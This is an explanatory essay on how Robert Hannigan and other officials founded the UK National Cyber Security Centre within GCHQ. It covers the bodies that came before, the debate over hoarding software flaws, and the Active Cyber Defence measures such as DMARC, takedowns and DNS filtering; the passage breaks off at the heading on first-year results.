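# Robert Hannigan and the founding of the UK National Cyber Security Centre

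## Why did Britain want a single cyber security centre, and where did Hannigan come in?

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government's public authority on protecting computers and networks from attack. It advises companies, public bodies and individuals, and leads the response to attacks of national significance. It began work in October 2016 as part of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the agency that gathers intelligence from communications and protects the government's own communications. Robert Hannigan, a civil servant, was director of GCHQ from November 2014 to April 2017, when ministers decided to create the centre and officials set it up.

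Between 2009 and 2015, British governments published two national cyber security strategies, spent several hundred million pounds and set up a series of new bodies. This left too many organisations giving advice, and their advice seemed unlikely to change behaviour much further. The centre was largely a response to these problems.

### Hannigan's career and his account of events

Hannigan joined the civil service in 2000 and spent his early years there working on Northern Ireland. In 2007 he became the prime minister's security adviser and head of security, intelligence and resilience at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. That year the tax authority lost 25 million child benefit records, and Hannigan ran the government's response. In *IA15*, a keynote speech to the government's conference for information security leaders, Hannigan (2015) recalled how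 badly losing data damages trust in public services and how much he had depended on GCHQ's security experts during the episode. He therefore already thought highly of those experts when he became head of GCHQ seven years later.

He was also the official responsible for the first national cyber security strategy, in 2009. The following year he became the Foreign Office's director-general for defence and intelligence, and the foreign secretary, William Hague, soon began chairing a cabinet committee on cyber security. So Hannigan had been close to the subject at every stage before he joined GCHQ. When Hannigan resigned in January 2017, Boris Johnson, by then foreign secretary, wrote that he had "set the groundwork for a major transformation of our cyber defences", according to Civil Service World's *GCHQ director Robert Hannigan steps down after two years in post* (2017). Such letters are customarily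 generous, and the passage doesn't specify who did what.

The fullest source on this is Hannigan's own *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Malcolm Chalmers, RUSI's deputy director-general, warned in the preface that it was a personal perspective and not a traditional research paper. Hannigan wrote it two years after leaving office, when he was European chairman of BlueVoyant, a company that sells cyber security services. Hague wrote an admiring foreword as RUSI's chairman, but he had overseen the policy as a minister, so his praise is not independent. Some of the evidence is also unavailable, because several turning points were private conversations and the letter in which Hague set the national ambition, to make Britain "the safest place to live and do business online", remains unpublished.

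The paper's dates can also be imprecise. Hannigan places discussions of a national centre in a committee under George Osborne, the chancellor of the exchequer, in "2014–15". But Osborne (2015), in *Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*, said the prime minister had asked him to chair that committee "earlier this year", meaning 2015. The error is small, but it is a reason not to rely on the paper for the exact order of events. In the paper's favour, Hannigan is frank about his own agency's failings, which someone protecting his reputation might have left out. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament and had no stake in the centre, also covered much of the same material in three reports between 2013 and 2016.

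### The bodies that came before

The UK Office of Cyber Security's *Cyber Security Strategy of the United Kingdom* (2009) already criticised the incoherence of a system in which different kinds of victim turned to different bodies for help after an attack. GCHQ's information security arm, the Communications–Electronics Security Group (CESG), ran an emergency team called GovCertUK for the public sector. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which Hannigan describes as part of the security service MI5, did similar work for the businesses behind essential services such as power and water. Police forces and the Serious Organised Crime Agency dealt with criminals.

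The government created two new bodies to address the problem of having too many. An Office of Cyber Security in the Cabinet Office would provide strategic leadership. A Cyber Security Operations Centre at GCHQ would watch for attacks, coordinate the response and improve the advice that reached businesses and the public. Hannigan calls this a "tentative first step towards coherence". By his count, some 15 departments, agencies and law enforcement bodies saw themselves as having a key role at the time. Very few of their people had the technical depth to support the advice they gave, and it was unclear which body would take charge of any given incident.

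The coalition government that took office in 2010 added money through its National Cyber Security Programme, which started with £650 million for the four years from April 2011. In 2013 the Treasury provided another £210 million, which extended the programme to a fifth year and brought the total to £860 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Update on the National Cyber Security Programme* (2014). Osborne used the £860 million figure in 2015 when he looked back on what the government had begun in 2010.

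Hannigan says that nearly 60 per cent of the spending went to GCHQ. The auditors sorted the money by purpose rather than recipient, but their figures are compatible with his. In the first three years, £253.8 million of the £434.1 million spent, or 58 per cent, paid for the national capability to detect and defeat the most advanced threats. In the third year alone, the share was just under half.

In 2013 the government set up another body, the Centre for Cyber Assessment, inside GCHQ, because ministers knew how to judge the seriousness of a terrorist threat but not of a cyber attack. That year it also launched CiSP, a partnership through which companies and officials could share information about threats as they appeared. In March 2014 it added CERT-UK, a national computer emergency response team, which Hannigan says came "rather belatedly in the view of some international partners". Each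 met a real need. CiSP had more than 500 member organisations by September 2014, but in a survey that year two-thirds of information security professionals still thought that government and industry did not share intelligence effectively.

The National Audit Office's *The UK cyber security strategy* (2013) put the number of government organisations delivering the strategy at fifteen. That matches Hannigan's figure, although the report counted organisations with a role in the strategy, whether or not they thought that role was central. The National Audit Office's *Protecting information across government* (2016) gave a figure of "at least 12". This count covered only teams at the centre of government that had a part in protecting official information, so the lower number does not show progress.

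Their list includes GCHQ, CESG and the Centre for Cyber Assessment as separate entries, although the last two were part of GCHQ. Some of what Osborne called the "alphabet soup of agencies" therefore belonged to a single organisation. Even so, none of the departments that the auditors interviewed understood what the various bodies were for. Departments often thought guidance from CESG and the infrastructure centre was compulsory when it was not, and the board most closely identified with information security had not met for almost two years.

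### Why CESG did not simply take charge

CESG looks like the obvious candidate to have led all this from the start. In Hannigan's account, only CESG and the infrastructure centre recruited and kept real experts within government, and the centre's group was small. CESG could also draw on GCHQ's long tradition in cryptography, including early work by James Ellis and his colleagues on public key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key.

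Hannigan gives several reasons why it was not ready. CESG had little power. It set cryptographic standards and advised on protecting state information, but it worked as a kind of consultant, and its influence and reputation varied between departments. Many GCHQ staff found making sure that officials managed their information properly duller than collecting intelligence on important targets, and they saw a posting to CESG as a step backwards or downwards.

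This last point deserves some weight because Hannigan had every reason to present GCHQ as the natural home of cyber security, and the remark does not help that case. He credits his two predecessors, David Pepper and Iain Lobban, with doing much to put things right. Under Lobban, GCHQ began to address the public in 2012 with *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, a guide for company boards that it wrote with other departments. By November 2015 the agency was putting about 400 pages of expert guidance on an open website. But publishing advice is much easier than answering to the whole country when something goes wrong, and CESG was used to serving government customers, often in secret.

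### Confusion in industry

Hannigan names two pressures that turned this untidy arrangement into a case for a single centre. One was confusion among the companies the advice was for. He writes that the most vocal critic was Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, who had made financial firms' resilience to cyber attack a regulatory priority for the Bank. Carney came to GCHQ's London office and told Hannigan that there were too many sources of government advice and that industry was keen to engage but did not know where to turn. Carney also told Osborne, which Hannigan thinks mattered more.

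The evidence for the conversation and its importance is Hannigan's own account. He adds that Osborne was "already keen to rationalise", so Carney had little persuading to do. The complaint itself has better support, because the National Audit Office heard it from industry in 2014, before Hannigan had started at GCHQ. Companies could choose between guidance from GCHQ, the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and the business department, as well as international and commercial standards. Industry representatives told the auditors that this range risked confusing readers. Small firms, which often have no IT staff, were the most exposed. Many of those interviewed wanted one identifiable person to speak for the government when a threat appeared.

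In June 2014, for example, the National Crime Agency announced that the public had two weeks to protect themselves against two pieces of malware, CryptoLocker and GOZeuS. It gave only general advice and sent people to another website, Get Safe Online, for the diagnostic tools. That site crashed under the traffic, so the agency redirected people to Get Safe Online's social media pages or to CERT-UK. People had paid attention to the warning, but for a time some of them could not reach the official help.

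### The plateau

The other pressure, which Hannigan considered more important strategically, was that persuasion was no longer improving security. Since 2010, the policy had been to encourage companies and individuals to protect themselves better. He writes that this brought a significant improvement and then "hit a plateau". There was a limit to how far businesses would or could go, and a security model that relied on everyone doing the right thing was bound to fail, so government would have to take on some of the burden.

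He says that "every survey of cyber readiness" pointed this way, but he does not name one. The auditors' 2014 report allows a partial test. Cyber Streetwise, a government awareness campaign, tracked how many people and firms followed its recommendations. Among small and medium-sized businesses, the share following at least 10 of 14 recommended practices had plateaued at just 8 per cent. Among citizens, however, 65 per cent followed at least 10 of 17, up two points in six months and in line with the campaign's target. Large companies were also improving. In a survey of company secretaries at Britain's 350 largest listed firms, 98 per cent knew of the *10 Steps* and 67 per cent had discussed cyber security at board level.

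The evidence supports Hannigan's claim for small firms but does not show a general halt. Even for small firms, the figures cover only months, and the National Audit Office suggested an innocent explanation, that a business with little money might sensibly concentrate on the few practices that mattered most to it. The figures do support a weaker claim, which is probably enough for his purposes: appeals to improve security reached the organisations that already had boards, budgets and IT departments, but left most of the others roughly where they were.

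The NCSC was meant to address both pressures, but they call for different remedies. The government can deal with conflicting advice by merging the advisers, without doing anything more for companies than it did before. A merger will not help if people ignore even good advice. In that case, the government must either compel them to act or protect them without relying on their cooperation. Neither argument settles whether a new centre should sit inside an intelligence agency.

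### The speech of November 2015

Hannigan made a version of the plateau argument publicly on 10 November 2015, a year into the job, in his *IA15* keynote. He spent much of the speech answering critics of the surveillance legislation then under consultation, who suspected GCHQ of wanting to weaken encryption. Towards the end he asked whether doing "even more, even better, along these same lines" would be enough, and left his audience of specialists with two questions.

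One concerned the market. For five years, he said, the government had explained the threat, taught people how to respond and accredited companies that sold protection. More than 1,200 companies had met the requirements of Cyber Essentials, the government's basic security standard. Yet standards were still too low, too few companies had taken up the schemes, and demand was patchy and was not generating supply. He said the forces that normally push an industry to improve, including regulation, insurance and legal liability, were "still immature". The 2019 paper explains the reasoning by comparing cyber security with cars. Manufacturers seldom put safety first in a new technology, and it took decades of regulation, insurance and market pressure to change that in the car industry. In cyber security that change had hardly begun, and customers carried the risk in the meantime.

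In the trade press, SC Magazine's *Free market is failing cyber-security, blasts GCHQ chief* put Hannigan's remarks more bluntly than he had. It also reported him as saying that it was not GCHQ's job to protect private infrastructure, a statement that does not appear in the transcript. In the transcript, he said that "something is not quite right" and that the country could not allow it to continue. He did not call for new regulation, and at least one executive the magazine consulted, Jonathan Sander of Lieberman Software, would have opposed it. Sander expected more laws to be ineffective and wanted the government to act as a clearing house instead, removing the names from companies' reports of attacks so that others could learn from them.

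His other question was whether the country could do much more "automatically" to defend itself. He said the internet's designers had not had security in mind, and that the digital economy works at scale because clever mechanisms run unattended. Perhaps engineers could build in features that automatically protected people from basic attacks. This directly addresses the plateau problem, since such protection does not depend on a small firm having read the guidance. It also fits Hague's ambition of 2010, which Hannigan explains as making Britain a hard enough target that criminals would go elsewhere, rather than making it perfectly safe. In the speech, he asked what would raise the cost of attacking the UK enough that far fewer people bothered.

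He said the proposed protections would be for "those who wanted them", would deal only with basic attacks, and would have to preserve a free and open internet. He did not say who would run them or how they would work, and he did not mention a new organisation. He told the conference that policy was for elected ministers, who would set it out "over the coming weeks and months".

On 17 November, a week after Hannigan's speech, Osborne announced a national cyber centre. He also said the government would explore whether internet providers could work together to divert their customers from addresses known to be harmful, an idea that became part of the Active Cyber Defence programme. According to Hannigan's later account, officials had already proposed a national centre to Osborne's committee and settled its main features during 2015, so he can hardly have been just speculating in his speech on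 10 November. The speech is good evidence of what he believed and how he wanted to prepare the industry for the plans, but it cannot show that the ideas began with him.

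## Why was the centre put inside an intelligence agency, and who decided?

Ministers decided during 2015 that the new centre would belong wholly to GCHQ. They thought the choice was obvious because GCHQ had the experts and the secret intelligence. Many departments wanted a looser arrangement, and outside critics later argued that an agency which breaks into computers should not also be responsible for protecting them.

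### From proposal to opening

After the 2015 general election, officials proposed a national centre to Osborne's committee. The centre would handle major incidents, share information about threats, give expert advice and take practical steps to make the country harder to attack. The committee also discussed at length whether the centre should promote skills and exports and make policy.

On 17 November 2015, Osborne announced a "National Cyber Centre" at GCHQ, saying it would open in 2016 and report to the agency's director. It was part of a plan costing £1.9 billion over five years. He also promised teams specialising in the security of particular industries, from banking to aviation.

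The Cabinet Office announced the centre's final name on 18 March 2016, in *New National Cyber Security Centre set to bring UK expertise together* (2016). Ciaran Martin, a career civil servant who ran GCHQ's cyber security work, would be chief executive, and Ian Levy, his technical director at GCHQ, would move with him. One of their first tasks was to write advice for the financial sector with the Bank of England, whose governor had complained about the confusion.

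The centre started work that October, eleven months after Osborne's speech, and the Queen opened its London headquarters on 14 February 2017. According to SC Media's *CyberUK 2017* (2017), Hannigan said in an on-stage interview at the centre's conference in March 2017 that "we rushed to set up NCSC" partly because intelligence committees were predicting a major attack by a state.

### Shared premises or a single command

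The main alternative was to move the existing bodies into the same premises under a coordinating mechanism, as Australia had done. Hannigan writes that many departments favoured this, not least because they would keep clear control of their own areas. He thought it might have improved coordination but would have fallen well short of what ministers wanted.

He does not explain why, but putting the bodies in one building would not have settled which of them took charge of an incident. A chief executive can tell an organisation to withdraw conflicting guidance or lend its experts, while a coordinator can only ask. A single command also meant that departments lost their say over people and work that had been theirs.

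Hannigan gave a slightly different account in late 2017, when he told Levi Maxey of The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that "we tried all sorts of different models" first. In the 2019 paper he says only that officials "toyed with" sharing premises. Perhaps in the interview he was counting the bodies that governments had set up since 2009 among those models.

### Why GCHQ?

The reason ministers gave most readily was GCHQ's expertise. Osborne told his audience at GCHQ that the agency was, "to very large degree", the answer to the question of who does cyber for the British government. David Cameron, the prime minister, similarly told Hannigan in private that many departments took part in discussions after an incident, but most of the questions went to GCHQ.

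GCHQ also had secret data and the means to analyse it. For some years officials had assumed that non-secret bodies such as CERT-UK could handle most incidents and call in GCHQ for the most sophisticated attacks by states. In practice, Hannigan says, GCHQ was both detecting and defending against a rising number of serious attacks. But he told Maxey that most information about attacks is unclassified and belongs to private companies, so the benefit came from letting the same people see both that information and the secret data.

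After leaving the centre, Martin described how this could work in evidence to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (*Oral evidence*, 2021). If hostile states switched from targeting energy companies to targeting universities, GCHQ's intelligence could reveal the change and the centre could shift its protection. Martin was hardly neutral, having led the centre for four years, but he no longer had an official position to defend.

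The remaining reason was that foreign intelligence agencies trusted GCHQ. Hannigan says GCHQ's complete ownership of the centre reassured them that the data they exchanged would be secure, and that they could not easily have dealt with a new civil service body. He adds that Mike Rogers, then director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), supported the centre, and that putting it within GCHQ would have been difficult without the NSA's backing.

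Of Hannigan's reasons, only the one about the allies clearly requires GCHQ to own the centre. An independent centre could have borrowed GCHQ's experts and received its intelligence, as centres on the Australian model did to some extent. The case for putting the centre inside GCHQ therefore rests heavily on what the allies would have accepted, and the only evidence for that is Hannigan's own account.

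### How the centre fitted into government

The centre absorbed CESG, CERT-UK, the Centre for Cyber Assessment and the cyber staff of the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure. In his message of 4 October 2016, *Making the UK the safest place to live and do business online*, Martin listed all four and welcomed readers to "GCHQ's new National Cyber Security Centre". All the staff belonged to GCHQ. The chief executive sat on GCHQ's board and reported to its director, who reported to the foreign secretary.

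Accountability to Parliament was less straightforward. A Cabinet Office minister had lead responsibility for the centre and the national strategy, but the centre ultimately reported to the foreign secretary. The Intelligence and Security Committee, the group of parliamentarians that scrutinises the intelligence agencies, oversaw the centre's secret work. Hannigan calls all this "still a work in progress". Martin was happier with it, and told the joint committee that having no single ministerial owner meant departments properly discussed decisions together.

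Hannigan considered it impossible and inappropriate to put the police and prosecutors under the centre's chief executive, because in Britain they are independent of ministers and officials. But almost every cyber attack is also a crime, so the National Crime Agency worked closely with the centre while keeping its own leadership. Martin said that exercises had taught the two sides to pass the lead between them, with intelligence officials taking charge of a major attack by a state and law enforcement able to lead when the attackers were criminals within reach of Western police.

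Hannigan and his colleagues also resisted proposals to make the centre a regulator. They thought bodies that already knew an industry would regulate it better, and that companies would tell the centre less if it could punish them. Martin offered some evidence for the second concern. When the European Union's data protection rules (GDPR) came into force with heavy fines, dealings between government and companies that had been attacked became more formal, and company lawyers took part more often.

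The centre instead advised the regulators. For example, it helped the Information Commissioner's Office judge whether a company had taken reasonable steps to protect personal data, but left enforcement to that office. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport took on skills policy, and local police remained responsible for most fraud complaints.

### Was it the first of its kind?

In the preface to Hannigan's paper, Malcolm Chalmers called the centre the first to unite government, intelligence agencies and the private sector "in one organisation". Hannigan, however, says that Australia had already launched "a similar body", the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which brought the relevant agencies together without putting them under the complete command of the Australian Signals Directorate, GCHQ's counterpart. He also writes that Israel and Singapore had found it easier than Britain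 to centralise this work under experts.

Chalmers's claim is true only if "one organisation" means a single chain of command with industry staff working inside it. Britain gave an intelligence agency full control of its national cyber centre before Australia did, but it did not invent such centres or the idea of bringing an intelligence agency into one. Australia put its centre wholly under the Signals Directorate in July 2018, after a review of its intelligence services. This suggests that Australian ministers also thought sharing premises was not enough, though it does not show that they were copying Britain.

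### A public face for a secret agency

Hannigan believed the centre could win technical experts' respect only by being more open than an intelligence agency normally is. Software engineers routinely publish their code and their reasoning so that others can find mistakes, and they would have little reason to trust advice from people who published neither. He also thought government could not do the job alone, because the internet was too big and, as he said in March 2017, government does not run it, "which is a good thing".

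The choice of building followed from this. Osborne wanted somewhere that felt different from a government department and welcoming to business. Despite some opposition, the centre took space in a new commercial development in Victoria, close enough to Whitehall for emergency meetings. A New Statesman reporter at the opening contrasted its two floors in a glass-walled office block with GCHQ's base at Cheltenham, which had armed guards and razor wire. Martin (2017), in *Ciaran Martin outlines how the NCSC aims to reduce the cyber threat*, gave a more practical reason, that London was the best place to coordinate security and manage incidents.

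Under a scheme called Industry 100, the centre also planned to bring in 100 people from private firms to work alongside its own officials. Few of them would have had security clearance, so the scheme depended on keeping most of the work unclassified, as Hannigan says the centre intended. The New Statesman reported that much of the operational work would remain classified. The two accounts are compatible, since writing guidance takes many people and needs few secrets, but visitors to Victoria saw only part of the organisation. Hannigan expected that several hundred staff would always have to work in high-security buildings in Cheltenham and elsewhere.

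The centre's experts also published the reasoning behind their advice, often in anonymous blogs, and invited others to disagree. Martin told the joint committee that this led to "ferocious arguments" among specialists and to many changes, though he gave no examples. When advice was too urgent to wait for outside criticism, an internal panel was on call day and night to check the technical content before publication.

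SC Media's report of the March 2017 interview correctly described the centre as an arm of GCHQ, but ended by referring to a decision, which was never made, to split GCHQ into two separate organisations.

### Resistance inside and outside government

Departments worried about losing control and accountability to an intelligence agency with an unusual culture. According to Hannigan, they were persuaded by the decision of Andrew Parker, the director general of MI5, to hand over the infrastructure centre's cyber staff. Parker was giving up his own staff, which presumably made it harder for other departments to insist on keeping theirs.

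There was also some political concern that companies might not want to confide in GCHQ after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence analyst, exposed surveillance by GCHQ and the NSA. Hannigan writes that industry was "universally in favour" of a centre built on deep expertise, and that the public had always supported GCHQ, but he cites nothing for either claim. "Universally" is hard to accept, because in March 2017 he himself said that Snowden's greatest effect had arguably been to "poison" relations between government and Silicon Valley, although they had since improved. He was probably thinking mainly of British banks, which wanted clear advice and had quite different reasons to like or dislike GCHQ from American firms holding their users' messages.

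He considered the resistance within GCHQ the greater challenge. Staff had built careers in an organisation even less public than MI5 or MI6, and many would now have to work in the open. The secret and public sides had strong incentives to distance themselves from each other. Even CESG was unsure whether it wanted responsibility for the whole country. The centre also took some of GCHQ's best people, which caused some consternation among those who stayed.

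Martin, who ran the centre, later identified another drawback of the arrangement. In ITPro's *NCSC founder details 'biggest regret' in underestimating organised cyber crime*, he said that having GCHQ as its parent had encouraged the centre to concentrate on hostile states, and that it had underestimated organised criminals, who were doing a great deal of the harm. His admission counts against the idea that GCHQ's knowledge of threats would naturally lead the centre to focus on the most damaging ones.

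### The conflict over software flaws

GCHQ looks for flaws in software. When it finds one, it can tell the manufacturer, who then fixes the flaw for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into the computers of terrorists or foreign governments. If it keeps the flaw secret, everyone else who uses the software remains exposed.

This objection became prominent after the WannaCry attack disabled computers in several NHS organisations in May 2017. WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, a tool for exploiting a flaw in Windows. The NSA is believed to have developed the tool, which hackers then published. At a University College London seminar the month after the attack, the security researcher Steven Murdoch called on the next government to separate the centre from GCHQ and make the two answer to different cabinet ministers. UKAuthority's *In the aftermath of WannaCry, experts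 call for watchdogs to be split* reports the argument, made at the seminar, that security agencies had conflicting roles because they were meant to make people safer but also made them less safe in order to watch them.

Emily Taylor, an associate fellow at the international affairs institute Chatham House, made the argument more fully in an article for *Wired*, which also appeared as Chatham House's *Take Cybersecurity Away From Spies* (2017). Taylor accepted that GCHQ had gained its new responsibilities through competence. But she argued that the centre could not properly warn companies such as Microsoft about software flaws if it was also hoarding them for GCHQ. She added that security staff who were troubled by the practice but could not easily object inside a secret agency might leak what they knew.

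Taylor overstated one part of the case by writing that WannaCry would not have happened if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA reportedly did tell Microsoft before the attack, and Microsoft had issued a fix that many victims had not installed. But an earlier warning would have given them more time to install it, and the attack showed that even the NSA could not keep such a tool safe.

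Hannigan had already answered some of this in his *IA15* speech of November 2015, in which he tried to correct three "myths". One was that the government wanted to ban encryption. He said that GCHQ advised people to use it, and that the government only wanted to be able to obtain information needed for national security and serious criminal cases with a lawful warrant. Another was that the government wanted manufacturers to build in "backdoors", or hidden ways around their own security. He denied this too and said he agreed with Tim Cook, the head of Apple, that products should be secure.

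These answers did not resolve the conflict between universal access under warrant and encryption designed so that even the company providing it cannot read the messages. A warrant served on such a company will not produce them, so the government could not have both. By 2021 Martin was telling the joint committee that people wanted this sort of privacy, and that the state would have to find ways to live with the consequences unless it wanted to weaken technology as a whole.

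The third myth was that GCHQ encouraged flaws and left them in place. "The truth is the opposite," Hannigan said. In two years the agency had reported flaws in every major mobile and desktop system, and Apple had publicly credited it with finding one in the iPhone's operating system that September. But these reports did not show how many flaws GCHQ had kept secret. Hannigan was more forthcoming after leaving office, telling Maxey that Britain and the United States released more than 90 per cent of the flaws they found but needed to keep some, because an agency that wanted to get into a terrorist network could not ask for the login details.

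Outsiders cannot check the 90 per cent figure, and it may not be the most useful measure, because a single flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure programs. The flaws most valuable to spies are often in widely used software.

In November 2018, GCHQ and NCSC's *GCHQ and the NCSC publish the UK Equities Process* acknowledged that the agency did not disclose every flaw. A technical panel and then a board consider how likely someone else is to find each flaw, who would be exposed if it stayed open and how much damage an attacker could do. The normal decision is to disclose. According to SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*, the centre's chief executive has the final say but can refer exceptional cases to the director of GCHQ and then the foreign secretary. Flaws that the NSA has shared with GCHQ do not go through the process.

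Levy used the publication to answer those who wanted to separate the centre from GCHQ. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, he argued that the rest of the intelligence community would keep looking for flaws after a split, but the centre would be much less likely to see them or have a say in what happened to them. He thought this would probably make the country less safe.

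This is a good reply to the claim that separation alone would end the hoarding, but a less persuasive defence of the existing structure. Parliament could give an independent centre a legal right to take part in these decisions, and the American process already involves several government agencies. In Britain, the official who makes the final decision reports to the head of the agency that wants to use the flaw. SecurityWeek quoted a report from the time in which a committee found "unresolved tensions" arising from the centre's place within GCHQ.

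The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who independently supervises the agencies' use of their surveillance powers, later agreed to examine the process at the GCHQ director's request. Regulations gave that role a legal basis on 8 December 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. This oversight makes it harder for GCHQ to ignore its own rules, but the public still doesn't know how many flaws the agency keeps secret, a figure Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure had asked for in 2018.

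### Who deserves the credit?

Accounts differ on where the idea came from. Banerjee (2020) reported in *NCSC chief executive Ciaran Martin to leave post* that Martin recommended the centre to ministers after the 2015 election. Martin has traced it to a conversation that year with Cameron, who was concerned about the growing number of attacks. Hannigan writes that "we put forward the idea", without saying who "we" were. These accounts are compatible if Cameron raised the problem and Martin developed a proposal that Hannigan, his superior, supported. None of the three accounts cites a document from the time.

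Osborne has the best claim to having made the decision. He chaired the committee, found the money, announced the centre and wanted it in a building that businesses would feel able to enter. Hague contributed earlier by leading the cabinet committee and setting the national ambition, but he left government before ministers settled the centre's form. In his foreword to Hannigan's paper, Hague praised his successors' choice to place the centre within GCHQ while opening part of its work to the public, calling it the "most crucial decision".

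Matthew Gould, a former ambassador to Israel, ran the Cabinet Office's cyber security team during the discussions and later built the government's skills programme. Parker's part was smaller but possibly decisive. Hannigan deserves credit for saying so, because he could easily have claimed to have won over the other departments himself. Martin, who had already spent more than a year reforming CESG, then had to merge several organisations.

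Hannigan's own contribution is harder to isolate. As director, only he could commit GCHQ to a public role that many of its staff did not want, release some of its best people and seek the support of his counterpart at the NSA. In his paper, he describes the reluctance within the agency in some detail but says very little about how he overcame it.

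## What was Active Cyber Defence, and did it make Britain harder to attack?

Active Cyber Defence was the centre's programme of largely automated measures against the crude attacks that criminals launch in bulk, such as forged emails, fake websites and common malware. Hannigan had asked publicly in November 2015 how far the country could defend itself automatically, and the programme was the practical answer. Within a year, websites impersonating the British government were staying online for much less time, and Britain was hosting a smaller share of the world's phishing sites, which trick people into handing over passwords or card details. It is much less clear whether criminals stole less from British people as a result.

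### The displacement bet

The programme started from Hague's ambition to make Britain "the safest place to live and do business online", a phrase that Hannigan says officials debated at length. It rested on a bet that better defences would push criminals towards easier targets elsewhere. Computing's *NCSC is monitoring the internet to block DDoS and other cyber attacks* quotes Ian Levy, the centre's technical director, as saying, "My job is not to beat cybercrime. It's to send it to France."

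Hannigan concedes that this may sound cynical, but he argues that other countries would improve their own security in response and that a reputation for good security would eventually attract investors to Britain. He also admits that the bet will stay untested for some time because meaningful measurements are so hard to collect.

Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) added in *UK Active Cyber Defence*, a King's College London study, that if one country after another cleaned up its networks, criminals would end up in fewer places, where governments might be able to put pressure on them in other ways. Both arguments depend on other countries following Britain, because otherwise the policy would only move the harm abroad.

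### Levy's list

While ministers and officials were still discussing the new centre, Hannigan and Martin asked Levy, then a leading figure in CESG, what he would do at national level if he could start with a clean sheet of paper. He soon came back with 12 actions, which he later refined into seven strands. Levy (2016), in *Active Cyber Defence*, gave the public an overview on 1 November 2016, and promised to publish data on what each measure achieved. In Hannigan's summary, the strands were:

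1. Repair the internet's basic protocols, so that attackers find it harder to divert British traffic. The main ones were the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send data, and SS7, which telephone networks use for signalling.
2. Make email trustworthy again, using the DMARC standard against messages that falsely claim to come from the government.
3. Look for malicious websites and ask the companies hosting them to take them down.
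4. Filter the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use, so that people cannot reach sites known to be harmful.
5. Improve the software people use, starting by warning visitors to government websites when theirs is out of date.
6. Help public bodies that lack their own security teams. An early example was Web Check, a free service that scans their websites for common weaknesses.
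7. Encourage alternatives to passwords for proving who someone is.

Members of the Intelligence and Security Committee later asked Hannigan why nobody had thought of this before. He replied that "no one had asked the obvious question of the right experts", which he attributed to the civil service's preference for generalists.

This isn't quite right, even on Hannigan's own evidence. He writes that the 2011 cyber security strategy led to "some early experiments" in active defence with British telecommunications companies, though he doesn't describe them. In his November 2015 speech, Osborne said that internet providers already diverted customers from known bad addresses. He also said that a system warning the tax authority, HMRC, about such addresses had saved £40 million in fraud for an investment of £1 million. DMARC was also an existing standard.

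Levy's contribution was to combine such measures into a national programme, with the government as its first customer, and to publish the results. That was a considerable achievement, but Hannigan goes too far in calling the programme "essentially the creation of one deep expert". His remark to the committee also reflects badly on GCHQ, because Levy already worked there and its leaders could have asked him sooner.

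### How the measures stop a fake tax refund

Suppose a criminal sends a million emails from the invented address taxrefund@gov.uk. Each says the recipient is owed money and links to a copy of the HMRC website that asks for card details.

DMARC works before anyone sees the message. The owner of a domain such as gov.uk publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its email, a key for checking the digital signature on genuine messages, and an instruction for handling messages that fail both checks. When the fake refund email arrives, the recipient's email provider looks up these records. The criminal's server is not on the list and cannot produce a valid signature, so the message fails. If the instruction is "reject", the provider refuses to deliver it, and if it is "quarantine", the message goes to the junk folder. The provider can also report the failure to the domain's owner, who learns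 that someone is using its name.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that in August 2018 criminals tried to send more than 200,000 emails in the name of an airport. The centre's system automatically detected the suspicious domain name, and the recipients' email providers never delivered the messages.

The protection works only if the recipient's email provider carries out the checks, and it covers only the real domain. A criminal can still register a similar-looking name, publish valid records for it and send the same email from there.

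Takedown deals with the website instead. Netcraft, a British internet company working for the centre, searches for fake government sites anywhere in the world and for phishing sites of any kind in Britain. When it finds the copied HMRC page, it asks the hosting company to remove it. Once the page is gone, the link in every copy of the email stops working. But the hosting company has to cooperate, and removal doesn't help anyone who has already entered their card details.

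DNS filtering can protect people while the site is still running. When someone clicks the link, their computer looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server. The centre worked with Nominet, which runs the registry of .uk names, to build a DNS service for the public sector that checks each request against a list of harmful sites. If the fake HMRC site is on the list, the service withholds the address and the page doesn't load. The service can only block a site that someone has already identified, so it may not protect the earliest victims.

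At first, the filter protected a civil servant who opened the email at work, but not a taxpayer who opened it at home. The other two measures helped both. None of the three depended on the recipient spotting the fraud. Computer Weekly reported that Levy counted spotting such fraud among the "impossible things" security experts had been asking of people.

### The fear of a national firewall

Filtering was the most controversial part of the programme, because a system that blocks fraudulent sites could also block sites the government dislikes. In September 2016 privacy groups raised concerns about a "Great British Firewall", a comparison with China's internet censorship. Hannigan says officials knew they had to pre-empt this criticism.

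They answered that the programme would be technically transparent, that private companies would deliver it to the public, and that anyone could opt out, a condition Hannigan calls "politically critical". The government would also try each measure on its own departments before deciding whether to extend it. When Osborne proposed filtering by internet providers in 2015, he had similarly said that a "hermetic seal" around the country was neither possible nor desirable.

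Having companies run the filter is probably the best of these safeguards. A list of the sites someone looks up can reveal a lot about them, and few people would want GCHQ to hold it. Under the plan, providers would keep those records and normally send the centre only headline statistics, such as how many clicks on phishing links they had stopped. The centre also had no power to make providers take part. The pilots could show that the filter worked, but not whether the public would accept it, because they covered civil servants, who already expect their employer to control what they can reach at work.

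Stevens and his colleagues thought the comparison with China was misleading but the underlying concern was legitimate. The centre had promised to share only information about cyber security threats, so that nobody could easily use the system for anything else. The researchers pointed out that other uses were still possible, and wanted the centre to explain how it would comply with human rights law. They had a similar worry about offering Web Check outside government, where charities and companies might not want a tool that reported their weaknesses to part of GCHQ. They supported the centre's own suggestion that bodies such as the Charity Commission could run it instead.

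### The first-year results

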